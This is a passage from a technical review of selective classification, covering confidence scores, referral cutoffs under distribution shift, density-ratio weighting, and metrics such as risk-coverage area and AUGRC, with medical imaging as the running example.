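The paper's second score, the geometric margin, divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer before taking the difference between the top two. This turns the logits into distances from the class boundaries in feature space. The geometric margin performed much like the plain logit margin in most of the experiments.

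The main tests combined in-domain and shifted cases. EVA, a large image network, classified ImageNet photographs mixed with either corrupted versions or photographs of objects outside its classes. Any answer to one of these outside photographs counts as an error. Another network identified animals in iWildCam's wildlife-camera images, including some from new locations. A third predicted the ratings of Amazon reviews, including some by new users. The table gives average error rates in per cent, first over all coverages and then over coverages of at most 10%, where the model answers only the cases it is most confident about.

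| Test data | All coverages, top probability | All coverages, logit margin | Up to 10%, top probability | Up to 10%, logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, clean and corrupted | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, clean and unknown objects | 12.6 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| iWildCam, old and new locations | 10.1 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Amazon, old and new users | 14.0 | 14.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

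The margin greatly improved EVA's most confident answers. Most of this gain again came from correcting a fault that was already present on clean photographs, where ranking by top probability gave an average error rate of 3.2% among the most confident answers, hardly better than the average over all coverages. The other two networks didn't have this fault, and the margin brought them essentially no benefit on these more natural shifts. On iWildCam, it did slightly worse than top probability where the model was most confident.

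Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did much worse. On iWildCam with the new locations, the plain maximum logit had an average error rate of 27.9%, and the energy score, a smoothed version of it, had 34.4%.

### Adding distance from the training data

A network's logits may mislead on an image unlike any it has seen, so a referral rule could measure how far the image's features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits, lie from those of the training images. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for comparing two such distances.

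They treat referral as a statistical test of whether the classifier is right. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best score is a likelihood ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Here p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among the cases the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) is the same for the cases it gets wrong. For any given limit on the share of correct answers referred needlessly, no other score catches more errors than this one.

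This ideal agrees with Chow's rule. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the answer is right = s(x) × a / (1 − a)

so ranking by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by the probability of a correct answer. If the top probability is an accurate estimate of that, it is already optimal. So is the logit margin, approximately, if the top two classes have nearly all the probability. The new element is a way to estimate the ratio without trusting the logits:

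1. Run the classifier on its labelled training images and store their features in two groups, one for correct and one for wrong predictions.
2. For a new image, find the k nearest neighbours in each group, with k between about 25 and 50.
3. Take the average log distance to the wrong group and subtract the average log distance to the correct group. A high value means that the image resembles those the classifier gets right.
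4. Add the logit margin, multiplied by a weight λ that keeps either part from dominating.

A second version replaces steps 2 and 3 with Mahalanobis distances, which account for how the features vary and correlate. It measures the squared distance to the nearest class centre in each group and again subtracts the correct group's distance from the wrong group's.

The theory covers shifted data if p_c and p_w describe the cases at the new site, but the method estimates both from the training images, so it can miss a kind of error that did not occur in training. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the group of misclassified images is also nearly empty, and the developer would have to fill it from labelled held-out images.

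Heng and Soh tested the scores on ImageNet alone and on ImageNet pooled with shifted versions of it, including drawings, ImageNetV2 and the most severe corruptions. They used EVA, a ResNet-50, and CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to written labels. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve in per cent, averaged over seven image test sets for CLIP and four for EVA and the ResNet-50. The last column is for a language model tested on Amazon reviews, including some from new users.

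| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 8.4 | 5.4 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Logit margin | 5.7 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 9.8 | 5.6 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, right against wrong | 5.9 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Nearest neighbours plus margin | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
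| Mahalanobis plus margin | 5.1 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 |

Comparing the two groups worked far better than measuring the distance to training images in general. Still, most of the improvement over the top probability came from the logit margin, and distance added less. For the ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, distance without the logits was much worse than the top probability, and even the best combination lowered the average error rate by only 0.7 percentage points. On the pool with drawings, the ResNet-50's top probability beat every alternative, with an error rate of 23.4% compared with 24.1% for the best combination.

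The method also uses a lot of labelled data. With CLIP on clean ImageNet, the margin alone gave an area of 4.83%. Adding the nearest-neighbour score lowered it to 3.98% when Heng and Soh used all the labelled images, but only to 4.81% when they used 0.1% of them, roughly one per class.

A simpler distance can perform worse than confidence and weaken a score that includes it. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. He compared confidence with the distance to the centre of the predicted class, and with a logistic regression that combined the top probability, entropy and distance. He measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen error as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen correct answer. The result was 0.923 for both the top probability and the entropy, 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for the combination.

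The combination did the most damage among the most confident answers. The network misclassified 8 of the 5,000 images that entropy ranked as most trustworthy, and 34 of the combination's top 5,000. Among the top 9,000, the counts were almost equal, at 281 and 286. Gogulapati suggests that noise in the distance may disrupt an already good ranking among the many images with nearly identical high confidence.

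The weaker ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. With 250 labelled images to set the cutoff and a 5% error limit, the network could answer 71% of the test images using entropy, but no cutoff for the combination met the limit with the required statistical confidence.

ShiftGuard shows that combining signals can make a good score worse, but it covers only one training run of one network and contains no shifted images. Its distance score also uses only correctly classified images, so it does not test the comparison between correctly and incorrectly classified images that Heng and Soh propose.

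### Benchmarks that favour the baseline

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, including tissue slides, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and the EyePACS retinal photographs. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, distances between features and a separate network trained to predict errors. None of the more advanced methods consistently beat the top softmax probability.

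Bernhardt and colleagues studied in-domain errors, not domain shift. Two of their datasets, the chest X-rays and EyePACS, had only two classes, so some of the scores necessarily ranked the cases in the same order. They state that temperature scaling has no effect on error detection. This is true for two classes, but with many classes temperature scaling can change which errors are detected, as it does for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

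Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added tests under shift, using images from hospitals or laboratory batches absent from training, unfamiliar variants of disease and corrupted images. They call a wrong answer with high confidence a silent failure. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in per cent for some of their shifts. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate confidence, and the method of DeVries and Taylor trains a confidence output together with the classifier.

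| Score | Chest X-rays, other collections | Cell microscopy, new batches | Skin lesions, new types | Lung nodules, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 23.1 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 12.1 |
| Top probability with Monte Carlo dropout | 22.1 | 31.8 | 49.3 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet | 22.8 | 61.9 | 51.1 | 15.7 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 23.5 | 51.4 | 45.5 | 20.2 |

No published method consistently beat the top probability. Averaging it over several dropout passes gave the best overall results, but the improvement was small. The evaluation measure reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking, so a method that changes the training can score badly because the classifier is less accurate or because the ranking is worse. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the systems was reliable enough for clinical use.

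A method's success on one shift also did not reliably predict its success on another. The DeVries and Taylor method performed best when skin images from one hospital were held out as the new site, so a developer who tested only on that hospital would have chosen it with some confidence. It fell behind when another hospital was held out.

Outside medicine, *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller et al., 2023) tested nine scores with nine classifiers on six datasets, each time on a domain the classifier had not seen. Müller and colleagues set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the scores on in-domain validation data and measured how much accuracy rose on the cases that remained. Liang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that existing scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs are not good enough for selective classification under shift.

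These negative results do not directly contradict the gains on ImageNet, because neither medical benchmark included the logit margin or the p-norm score. The studies in which those scores did better used mainly photographs of everyday objects, often with 1,000 classes, where small probabilities on unlikely classes can add up. A medical classifier with eight or ten classes has fewer unlikely classes, so the scores seem likely to help less, but how much they help has to be measured.

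### Choosing a score

For a developer with a trained classifier, the evidence supports the following order:

1. Count the logits that compete in each decision. If there are two, or one for each disease, keep the top probability and work on the boundary or the cutoffs. A retinal model that chooses between five grades of disease has enough logits for a new score to matter.
2. Draw the in-domain risk-coverage curve for the top probability. If the error rate stops falling well above zero, or rises again at low coverage, the network may have the same fault as EfficientNet-V2-XL.
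3. On a few hundred labelled in-domain cases, compare the top probability with the logit margin and with the p-norm score for values of p around 5. Keep the baseline if the difference is small. Cattelan and Silva ignored reductions of less than 0.01 in the normalised area.
4. Confirm the choice on labelled cases from the new site. If there are none, a score that clearly repairs an in-domain fault is still a reasonable choice, since such repairs carried over to shifted ImageNet photographs.
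5. Try the distance scores last. They require access to the network's features and to many labelled images, including enough errors, and they should be combined with a score based on the logits.

In step 3, the number of errors matters more than the number of cases. A classifier with 93% accuracy makes about 35 errors in 500 cases, and a few of them can change which score looks best. With fewer than 500 labeled cases, the top probability is the safer choice.

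A new score is much less likely to help if the in-domain curve is sound and only the curve from the new site falls. EVA and EfficientNet-V2-XL improved so much because their top probability already ranked errors badly on clean photographs. On iWildCam and Amazon reviews, changing the score made almost no difference for the networks without that fault.

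## Setting the referral cutoff for a workload or an error limit

A confidence score ranks cases, but the clinic has to choose the cutoff below which the model refers them to specialists. A workload limit caps the share of cases referred, for example at 20%. An error limit caps the share of wrong diagnoses among the cases the model answers, for example at 2%.

Unlabelled images from the new site are enough to set the cutoff for a workload limit, but an error limit requires labelled images from that site or an assumption that justifies using in-domain labels instead.

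### Keeping the old cutoff

Suppose a developer sets the cutoff on in-domain data for an error limit of 5%. In the earlier example with normally distributed logits, the model then answers only when the logit is at least 1.8 from zero, and refers 43% of patients. The table shows the effect of keeping this cutoff at a new site. The last column gives the error rate if the clinic instead uses unlabelled images to reset the cutoff so that the model again refers 43%.

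| New site | Referral rate, old cutoff | Error rate, old cutoff | Error rate, cutoff reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43% | 5% | 5% |
| Camera doubles every logit | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| Camera halves every logit | 79% | 1% | 5% |
| Camera adds 1.5 | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| Camera adds 1.5, 10% prevalence | 57% | 27% | 30% |

Doubling or halving the logits leaves the patients in the same order, so resetting the cutoff restores both the referral rate and the error rate. Adding 1.5 to the logits changes the order and doubles the error rate, and resetting the cutoff barely lowers it. The referral rate hardly changes, so monitoring the workload would not reveal the problem.

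With labelled cases, the clinic could find a stricter cutoff that meets the 5% limit, but it would have to refer 65% of patients in the fourth row and 98% in the last. Subtracting the 1.5 first would restore a 5% error rate with 43% referred in both rows. It is therefore better to correct the decision boundary before setting the cutoff.

### A cutoff for a workload limit

To refer 20% of cases, the developer runs the model on a batch of unlabelled images from the new site and puts the cutoff at the 20th percentile of their confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, use this method for a network with a built-in referral output, and give a margin for the sampling error:

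ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

When the cutoff is set using 1,000 unlabelled images, the true referral rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the target with probability at least 95%. This margin is cautious because it covers every possible target. At a target of 20%, a normal approximation gives a margin of 2.5 points for 1,000 images, and about 1,500 images would reduce it to 2 points.

As with recentring, training images are unsuitable for setting the cutoff, even without a domain shift. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the CIFAR-10 training images to set cutoffs for the top softmax probability. When they aimed to answer 75% of the test images, the network answered only 64%. Across six targets, the average miss was 12 percentage points.

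A cutoff controls the average workload, but not the workload on a particular day. With 100 patients a day and a 20% target, referrals would range from about 12 to 28 on most days. A clinic with 20 appointments could instead rank the day's patients at closing time and refer the 20 with the lowest confidence scores.

### A cutoff for an error limit

With labelled cases from the new site, it is tempting to choose the cutoff at which the observed error rate is 2%. But the true error rate at that cutoff may well be higher, especially if the developer has tried many cutoffs and kept the one that looked best. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe a procedure that allows for both problems. The developer chooses an error limit and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, then proceeds as follows:

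1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence and take the score of the middle case as the first candidate cutoff.
2. Count the cases n that the model would answer at this cutoff, and the errors k among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound b for the true error rate.
4. If b is below the limit, try a lower cutoff, which lets the model answer more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Halve the search range each time, and stop after t tries, where t is log₂ m rounded up.

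The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/t, summed over j = 0, …, k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate is b. Dividing δ by t corrects for trying several cutoffs. The procedure returns the last cutoff it tried and the bound for that cutoff. If the score ranks cases badly, this bound can be far from the limit, so the developer has to check the bound before using the cutoff.

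The correction's weakness is that it counts only the cutoffs tried, although the search uses the labels to decide which ones to try. A safer method is for the developer to fix a short list of cutoffs in advance, using other data, and divide δ by the number of cutoffs on the list. Alternatively, the developer can choose one cutoff using part of the labelled sample and test it on the rest, which requires no correction.

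Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their procedure with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 labelled images and an error limit of 1%, it kept the network's predictions for 79% of the test images, and 0.9% of those predictions were wrong. On ImageNet, with about 25,000 labelled images and a limit of 2%, it kept VGG-16's predictions for only 23% of the test images, and 1.3% of those were wrong. Every test error rate they report was below its bound.

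### How many labelled cases it takes

If the model makes no errors among the n cases it answers, the bound for a single cutoff simplifies to

b = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If a classifier makes no errors on 300 answered cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1.0%. If the developer has tried ten cutoffs, the bound rises to 1.8%.

The next table gives the number of answered cases needed to support a 2% limit at 95% confidence, rounded to the nearest ten.

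| Errors found | Answered cases, one cutoff | Answered cases, ten cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 260 |
| 1 | 240 | 370 |
| 2 | 310 | 460 |
| 5 | 520 | 700 |
| 10 | 840 | 1,060 |

These numbers exclude referred cases. If the model refers 43% of patients, specialists have to label about 530 random cases to get 300 that the model answers.

Confirming that a model meets the limit takes far more labels when its error rate is only just below the limit than when it is far below. If the true error rate is 1%, a test on 600 answered cases would confirm the 2% limit only about 60% of the time, and a test on 1,000 would do so about 79% of the time.

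An overall error limit can also be too easy to meet when disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model that labels every patient healthy has an error rate of 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work, but the same binomial bound works if the developer counts only diseased patients. To show that the model detects at least 85% of the diseased patients it answers for, the developer needs a sample of at least 19 such patients, even if the model detects every one. At 2% prevalence, that takes about 950 answered cases.

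The guarantee holds only for data like the labelled sample. If the developer labels in-domain cases and the clinic then installs the camera that adds 1.5, the error rate is 11% rather than the intended 5% or less, however many cases the developer labelled. A larger validation set reduces sampling noise but not the error from distribution shift, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* treats the two as separate sources of error.

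### Weighting in-domain labels

A hospital without labels from the new site may still have plenty from the old one. Under covariate shift, it can reuse them by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are more common at the new site. The weight is the density ratio,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is how common inputs like x are at the new site and p(x) is how common they are in-domain. The estimated error rate at a cutoff is then the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all the answers. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out a related method, which takes the cutoff from a weighted quantile of the labelled cases' scores. Both need in-domain cases of every kind that occurs at the new site.

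The hospital has to estimate the ratio, but much of the theory assumes that it is bounded or known exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) estimates the ratio with a standard technique, training a second classifier to tell in-domain cases from new ones. The weight is the predicted probability that a case is new divided by the probability that it is in-domain, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. With samples of equal size, a case that has a 75% predicted probability of being new has a weight of 3.

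Large weights make the labelled sample much less informative. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight w is about 21 for one group of cases and 0.99 for the rest. Any bound scaled by the largest weight is then based, in effect, on a sample 21 times smaller. For example, in rejection sampling, one of the methods the paper compares, the developer keeps each in-domain case with probability w/21 so that the remaining cases resemble a random sample from the new site. Of 2,000 answered cases, about 95 would remain, and even with no errors among them, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3.1%.

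Given the ratios in this example, the group makes up about 1% of the new cases but only 0.05% of the in-domain ones. The 2,000 labelled cases would include about one member of the group, and its label would have to represent the whole group.

When the domains barely overlap, a few cases dominate the estimate. In the simulation by Srivastava and colleagues, the shift raises the mean of the second feature from 0 to 5. Based on this feature alone, the density ratio is exp(5x₂ − 12.5). A typical in-domain point has a weight of 0.000004, while the most extreme of 1,000 points would have a weight of about 40, often more than half the total weight. The estimated error rate would then depend largely on whether the model classified that one point correctly.

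A common remedy is to clip extreme weights, as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* does at the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the simulation, this would give the top 50 points equal weight and make the estimate steadier. But those points would average only about 2 on the second feature, far from 5, so the estimate still would not describe the new site. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise notes that large ratios may require larger samples, truncating them generally introduces bias, and estimating them adds further error.

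Even exact weights would give the wrong answer in this simulation, because the shift also changes how likely a given point is to belong to each class, which violates the covariate shift assumption. A separate warning sign is a classifier that can tell old images from new ones almost perfectly, because the domains then overlap too little for weighting.

Weighting is more stable under a pure prevalence shift, where the weight depends only on the class. If prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, each diseased case gets a weight of 0.2 and each healthy case gets 1.8. The hospital needs to know the new prevalence but not the density of the images.

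### Tests of frozen cutoffs

Two studies from 2026 kept a cutoff fixed while the data changed. Both concern models that answer questions about images or video, so they are only indirect evidence for medical classifiers.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (*SIEVES*, April 2026) trained a small model to score the answers of larger ones. It checks whether the answering model zoomed in on the right part of the image and whether the answer fits what is visible there. They chose a cutoff using 3,695 held-out answers from one model, Pixel-Reasoner, then applied it unchanged to answers from another, OpenAI's o3, on five new datasets.

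The cutoff was chosen to maximise a total score in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4 and an abstention scores 0. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected total if the chance of error is below 20%. The table gives the results on the five datasets.

| Dataset | Error rate, all questions | Share answered | Error rate, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, small details in photographs | 14.1% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
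| HR-Bench-8k, very large images | 18.0% | about 9% | 2.0% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, mixed practical tasks | 41.3% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| VizWiz, photographs by blind users | 53.1% | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| AdVQA, questions written to fool a model | 27.6% | about 15% | 13.2% |

The same cutoff led to error rates from 2.0% to 16.9% among the answered questions. The error rate before abstention predicted these rates poorly. MME-RealWorld-Lite had a higher error rate than AdVQA before abstention, but a much lower one among the answered questions.

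Some of these differences could be due to chance. The 3.3% on V* Bench comes from two errors in about 61 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 10%. The VizWiz figure is based on more than 350 answers and clearly differs from the lowest error rates. About a third of the VizWiz questions have no valid answer, so any answer to them counts as an error. The cutoff was set on multiple-choice questions whose options always included the right answer, so this kind of error could not occur there.

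Answering was still worthwhile on all five datasets when the penalty for an error was 4 points. When the penalty was 10 points and the cutoff was reset to match, the penalties on VizWiz outweighed the points from correct answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach conclude that the scores transfer in many settings, but that the results "do not establish OOD risk control", meaning control of the error rate on data from a different source.

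In the other study, the error rate barely changed but the workload rose. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames of each video, then only 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. At a fixed cutoff of 0.71, the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate went from 9.4% to 9.3%. If people had handled the remaining questions, their workload would have risen by more than a quarter.

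Without abstention, losing two thirds of the frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames often did not matter. A large fall in confidence would therefore have been unjustified, although Ortiz argues that confidence should have fallen much further. The stable error rate is also uncertain, because it rests on 15 errors in 161 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

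Another test in the same study is better evidence of overconfidence. Ortiz asked the model to answer with a single letter and used the model's probability for that letter as its confidence. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy nearly doubled, and a cutoff based on this probability would have had little effect on the additional errors.

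Stated confidence also makes it hard to meet a workload limit exactly, because the model uses only a few values, such as 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the cutoff from 0.625 to 0.71 cut the share of questions answered from 87.7% to 63.7%. For the model to answer 75%, a developer would probably have to break ties at random or with a second score.

### When to reset the cutoff

The clearest reasons to reset the cutoff are new equipment and software updates that alter the images. The clinic can reset a workload cutoff as soon as it has a few hundred unlabelled images. It should treat a cutoff set for an error limit as unverified until specialists have labelled new cases, and have them check the model's answers in the meantime.

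A change in the referral rate is another reason to review the cutoff. With 500 patients a week and a target of 20%, the weekly rate would vary by chance between about 16% and 24% in most weeks. A rate that stays outside this range means the scores have changed. Resetting the cutoff to restore the old workload is only a first step, because the error rate may have changed too.

A steady referral rate is not enough to show that the cutoff still works, as the camera that adds 1.5 demonstrates. The clinic therefore also needs regular audits, in which specialists label a random sample of the cases the model answered. With an error limit of 2% and 300 answered cases, the result could be read as follows:

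- No errors or one error supports the limit at 95% confidence.
- Between two and ten errors leave the question open, and the clinic needs a larger audit.
- Eleven or more errors are good evidence that the model exceeds the limit, since a model with a true error rate of 2% would make that many in only about 4% of audits.

If an audit fails and most of the confident errors lie on one side of the decision boundary, moving the boundary may require far fewer referrals than a stricter cutoff. Either change needs a new test on fresh cases.

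## Measuring the gain over baseline uncertainty measures

A developer can judge whether a new referral rule is worth adopting by comparing its referral curve with that of a baseline measure, such as predictive entropy, on the same labelled cases. Papers usually reduce each curve to one number, and which rule scores better can depend on the number used.

### The summary measures

The area under the referral curve is the average performance on the retained cases over all referral rates, so higher is better. Srivastava and colleagues compute it by averaging accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC over referral rates from 0% to 95% in steps of one percentage point. The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average error rate over all coverages, so lower is better.

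Srivastava and colleagues use the abbreviation AURC for the first area and Cattelan and Silva use it for the second, so a high AURC is good in one paper and bad in the other. For accuracy, the two areas add up to one if they cover the same range of referral rates, but the area under an AUROC referral curve has no such counterpart.

The risk-coverage area depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks the cases. A classifier with 70% accuracy and a perfect ranking has an area of 0.05, and so does one with 95% accuracy and a random ranking. Two further measures try to separate the ranking from the accuracy:

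excess area = area − ideal area

normalised area = (area − ideal area) / (error rate without referral − ideal area)

An ordering that puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one gives the ideal area. A random ordering has an expected area equal to the error rate without referral. Cattelan and Silva proposed a normalised area, which rescales these values so that the ideal ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. An ordering that is worse than random scores above 1.

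Coverage at a required accuracy is easier to explain to a clinic. It is the largest share of cases the model can answer while still reaching, say, 90% accuracy.

### Ten cases worked by hand

Suppose a model gets two of ten cases wrong, and the developer ranks the cases from the model's most confident prediction to its least. If the errors rank 5th and 10th, the error rates among the first one, two, three cases and so on are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. Their mean, 0.095, is the risk-coverage area. The ideal area, with the errors ranked 9th and 10th, is 0.031, and the random area is 0.2. The normalised area is (0.095 − 0.031) / (0.2 − 0.031), or 0.38.

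| Places of the two errors | Risk-coverage area | Excess area | Normalised area | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 (ideal) | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.02 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.38 | 40% | 0.06 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Random order, on average | 0.200 | 0.169 | 1 | Varies | 0.10 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 1.6 | None | 0.10 |
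| 1 and 2 | 0.486 | 0.455 | 2.7 | None | 0.18 |

The last column shows a newer measure, which the next part explains. When the errors are in places 1 and 2, the model is most confident where it is wrong, and a clinic would do better to refer patients at random.

A small change in the required accuracy can change coverage sharply. At 90% accuracy, the classifier can answer eight of the ten cases under the ideal ordering, but only four when the errors are in places 5 and 10. At 85%, it can answer nine under either ordering.

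The normalised area can mislead when a rule changes the diagnoses, as recentring does. Suppose moving the boundary corrects the error in place 10 but leaves the one in place 5. The risk-coverage area improves from 0.095 to 0.085, but the normalised area worsens from 0.38 to 0.83, because a model with only one error has a much lower random area. Comparing the unnormalised areas is safer for such rules. When neither of two rules changes any diagnosis, all three areas rank them the same way.

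### The weight of a few confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the risk-coverage area depends too heavily on a few very confident errors. With N cases, an error in place t contributes

(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

to the area. With 1,000 cases, moving an error from second place to first raises the area as much as moving one from last place to about 368th.

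In the table's example, there are 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Errors in places 5 and 6 put 8 of these pairs in the wrong order, and so do errors in places 1 and 10. But the area is well below the random area in the first case and well above it in the second.

The risk-coverage area can even be lower, and so better, for a worse classifier. A classifier with errors in places 4, 5 and 6 has lower accuracy than one with errors in places 1 and 10, and a larger share of its pairs are misordered (12 of 21), yet its area is 0.259 against 0.303. The excess and normalised areas both derive from this area, so neither removes the problem in general.

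Traub and colleagues propose counting undetected errors as a share of all cases, including the referred ones. If the model answers five of ten cases and gets one wrong, the error rate among answered cases is 0.2, but the share of undetected errors is 0.1. They call the average of this share over all coverages the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. For a classifier with accuracy a,

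AUGRC = (1 − R) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

where R is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Put another way, if one draws two cases at random, AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better. It always improves when accuracy or R improves and the other stays the same. The classifier with three errors gets 0.165, worse than the 0.10 of the one with two.

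Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of the datasets when AUGRC replaced the risk-coverage area. On CIFAR-10, entropy from Monte Carlo dropout had a better risk-coverage area than a rival with both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. The rival's poor result came largely from four of its 446 errors, all among its most confident 27% of answers. The images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Retinal grades also contain labelling mistakes, so a few of those could change the result of a comparison there too.

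AUGRC is a better default for comparing rules over all referral rates, but it does not replace the error rate at the rate a clinic will use. At any single coverage, the quantity that AUGRC averages is the error rate multiplied by the coverage, so both measures agree on which rule is better. But AUGRC gives low coverages little weight in its average, and a clinic that lets the model answer only its most confident 10% of cases should worry about errors in that group. Traub and colleagues keep the ordinary error rate for assessing a fixed cutoff, and suggest using a partial area when some coverages are irrelevant.

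### AUROC on the retained cases

Each point on an AUROC referral curve compares a different set of patients, because each referral removes some of the diseased–healthy pairs on which AUROC depends. If 200 diseased patients and three healthy ones remain, moving one healthy patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.33. AUROC is undefined once only one class remains, which is why Srivastava and colleagues stop their curves at 95% referral. The curve can also jump upwards just before that point, as many of Band and colleagues' curves did over the last few cases, when nearly all the remaining predictions were correct.

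Changing the mix of predicted classes can change AUROC without changing accuracy. Suppose 90% of the healthy predictions and 90% of the disease predictions are correct, and the logits carry no further information within either group. A rule that keeps only disease predictions has 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5. A rule that keeps equal numbers of both also has 90% accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.9.

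This matters for judging split referral, which preserves the mix of predicted classes. At a given referral rate, it differs from ordinary referral only in how many cases it takes from each predicted class, so any difference in AUROC comes from that choice. Referring the same share of each predicted class at random would show how much of a gain needs no confidence ranking. This would also preserve the mix, and on average AUROC would be the same as without referral.

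On the Indian photographs, Srivastava and colleagues' vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.951 without referral. The area under its AUROC referral curve was 0.868 with ordinary referral and 0.964 with split referral. Random referral would have scored about 0.951, so it could have produced roughly 0.084 of the 0.097 gain over ordinary referral. This estimate is inferred from published averages, because Srivastava and colleagues did not test random referral. It suggests that split referral helped mostly by avoiding the harm that ordinary referral did. The same calculation gives a different result for their chest X-rays, where random referral would have done slightly worse than ordinary referral.

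### Balanced accuracy when prevalence changes

Accuracy changes with prevalence even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A model that detects 70% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones is 80% accurate when half the patients have the disease and 89% accurate when 5% do. Calling everyone healthy would be 95% accurate in the second population. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also notes that accuracy often fails under class imbalance and calls for evaluation measures that allow other losses.

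Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, is 80% in both populations and 50% for the model that labels everyone healthy. Srivastava and colleagues use it for their chest X-rays.

When disease is rare, half of balanced accuracy depends on very few patients. Among 1,000 X-rays with 2% prevalence, referring 70% at random leaves about six diseased patients, and one more missed diagnosis lowers balanced accuracy by 8 percentage points. Balanced accuracy also does not reflect the growing share of false alarms among disease predictions as prevalence falls. In the example above, 88% of disease predictions are correct at 50% prevalence and only 27% at 5%. A developer should therefore also report precision and the number of diseased patients the model wrongly clears. Referral can raise balanced accuracy on the retained cases just by sending most of the diseased patients to a specialist. That may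 be good for the patients, but it does not mean that the model has become better at finding disease.

### Controls for a fair comparison

A gain over entropy is convincing only if the comparison includes the following:

- Random referral. It leaves accuracy and AUROC unchanged on average, and repeating it many times shows how far chance alone moves the curve. Band and colleagues describe random uncertainty as the worst possible, but the ten cases show that a ranking can be much worse.
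- The ideal ordering. If the model's accuracy is a, perfect referral gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a, and a divided by the coverage above that.
- Entropy from the same model. Comparing a new rule on an ensemble with entropy from one network would credit the rule with the ensemble's better predictions. With two classes, top probability and entropy count as one baseline. Traub and colleagues obtained identical results for them on Camelyon17.
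- A plain sweep of the decision threshold. The developer tries a range of boundaries with ordinary referral around each, picks the best on tuning cases, and checks whether the new rule still does better.
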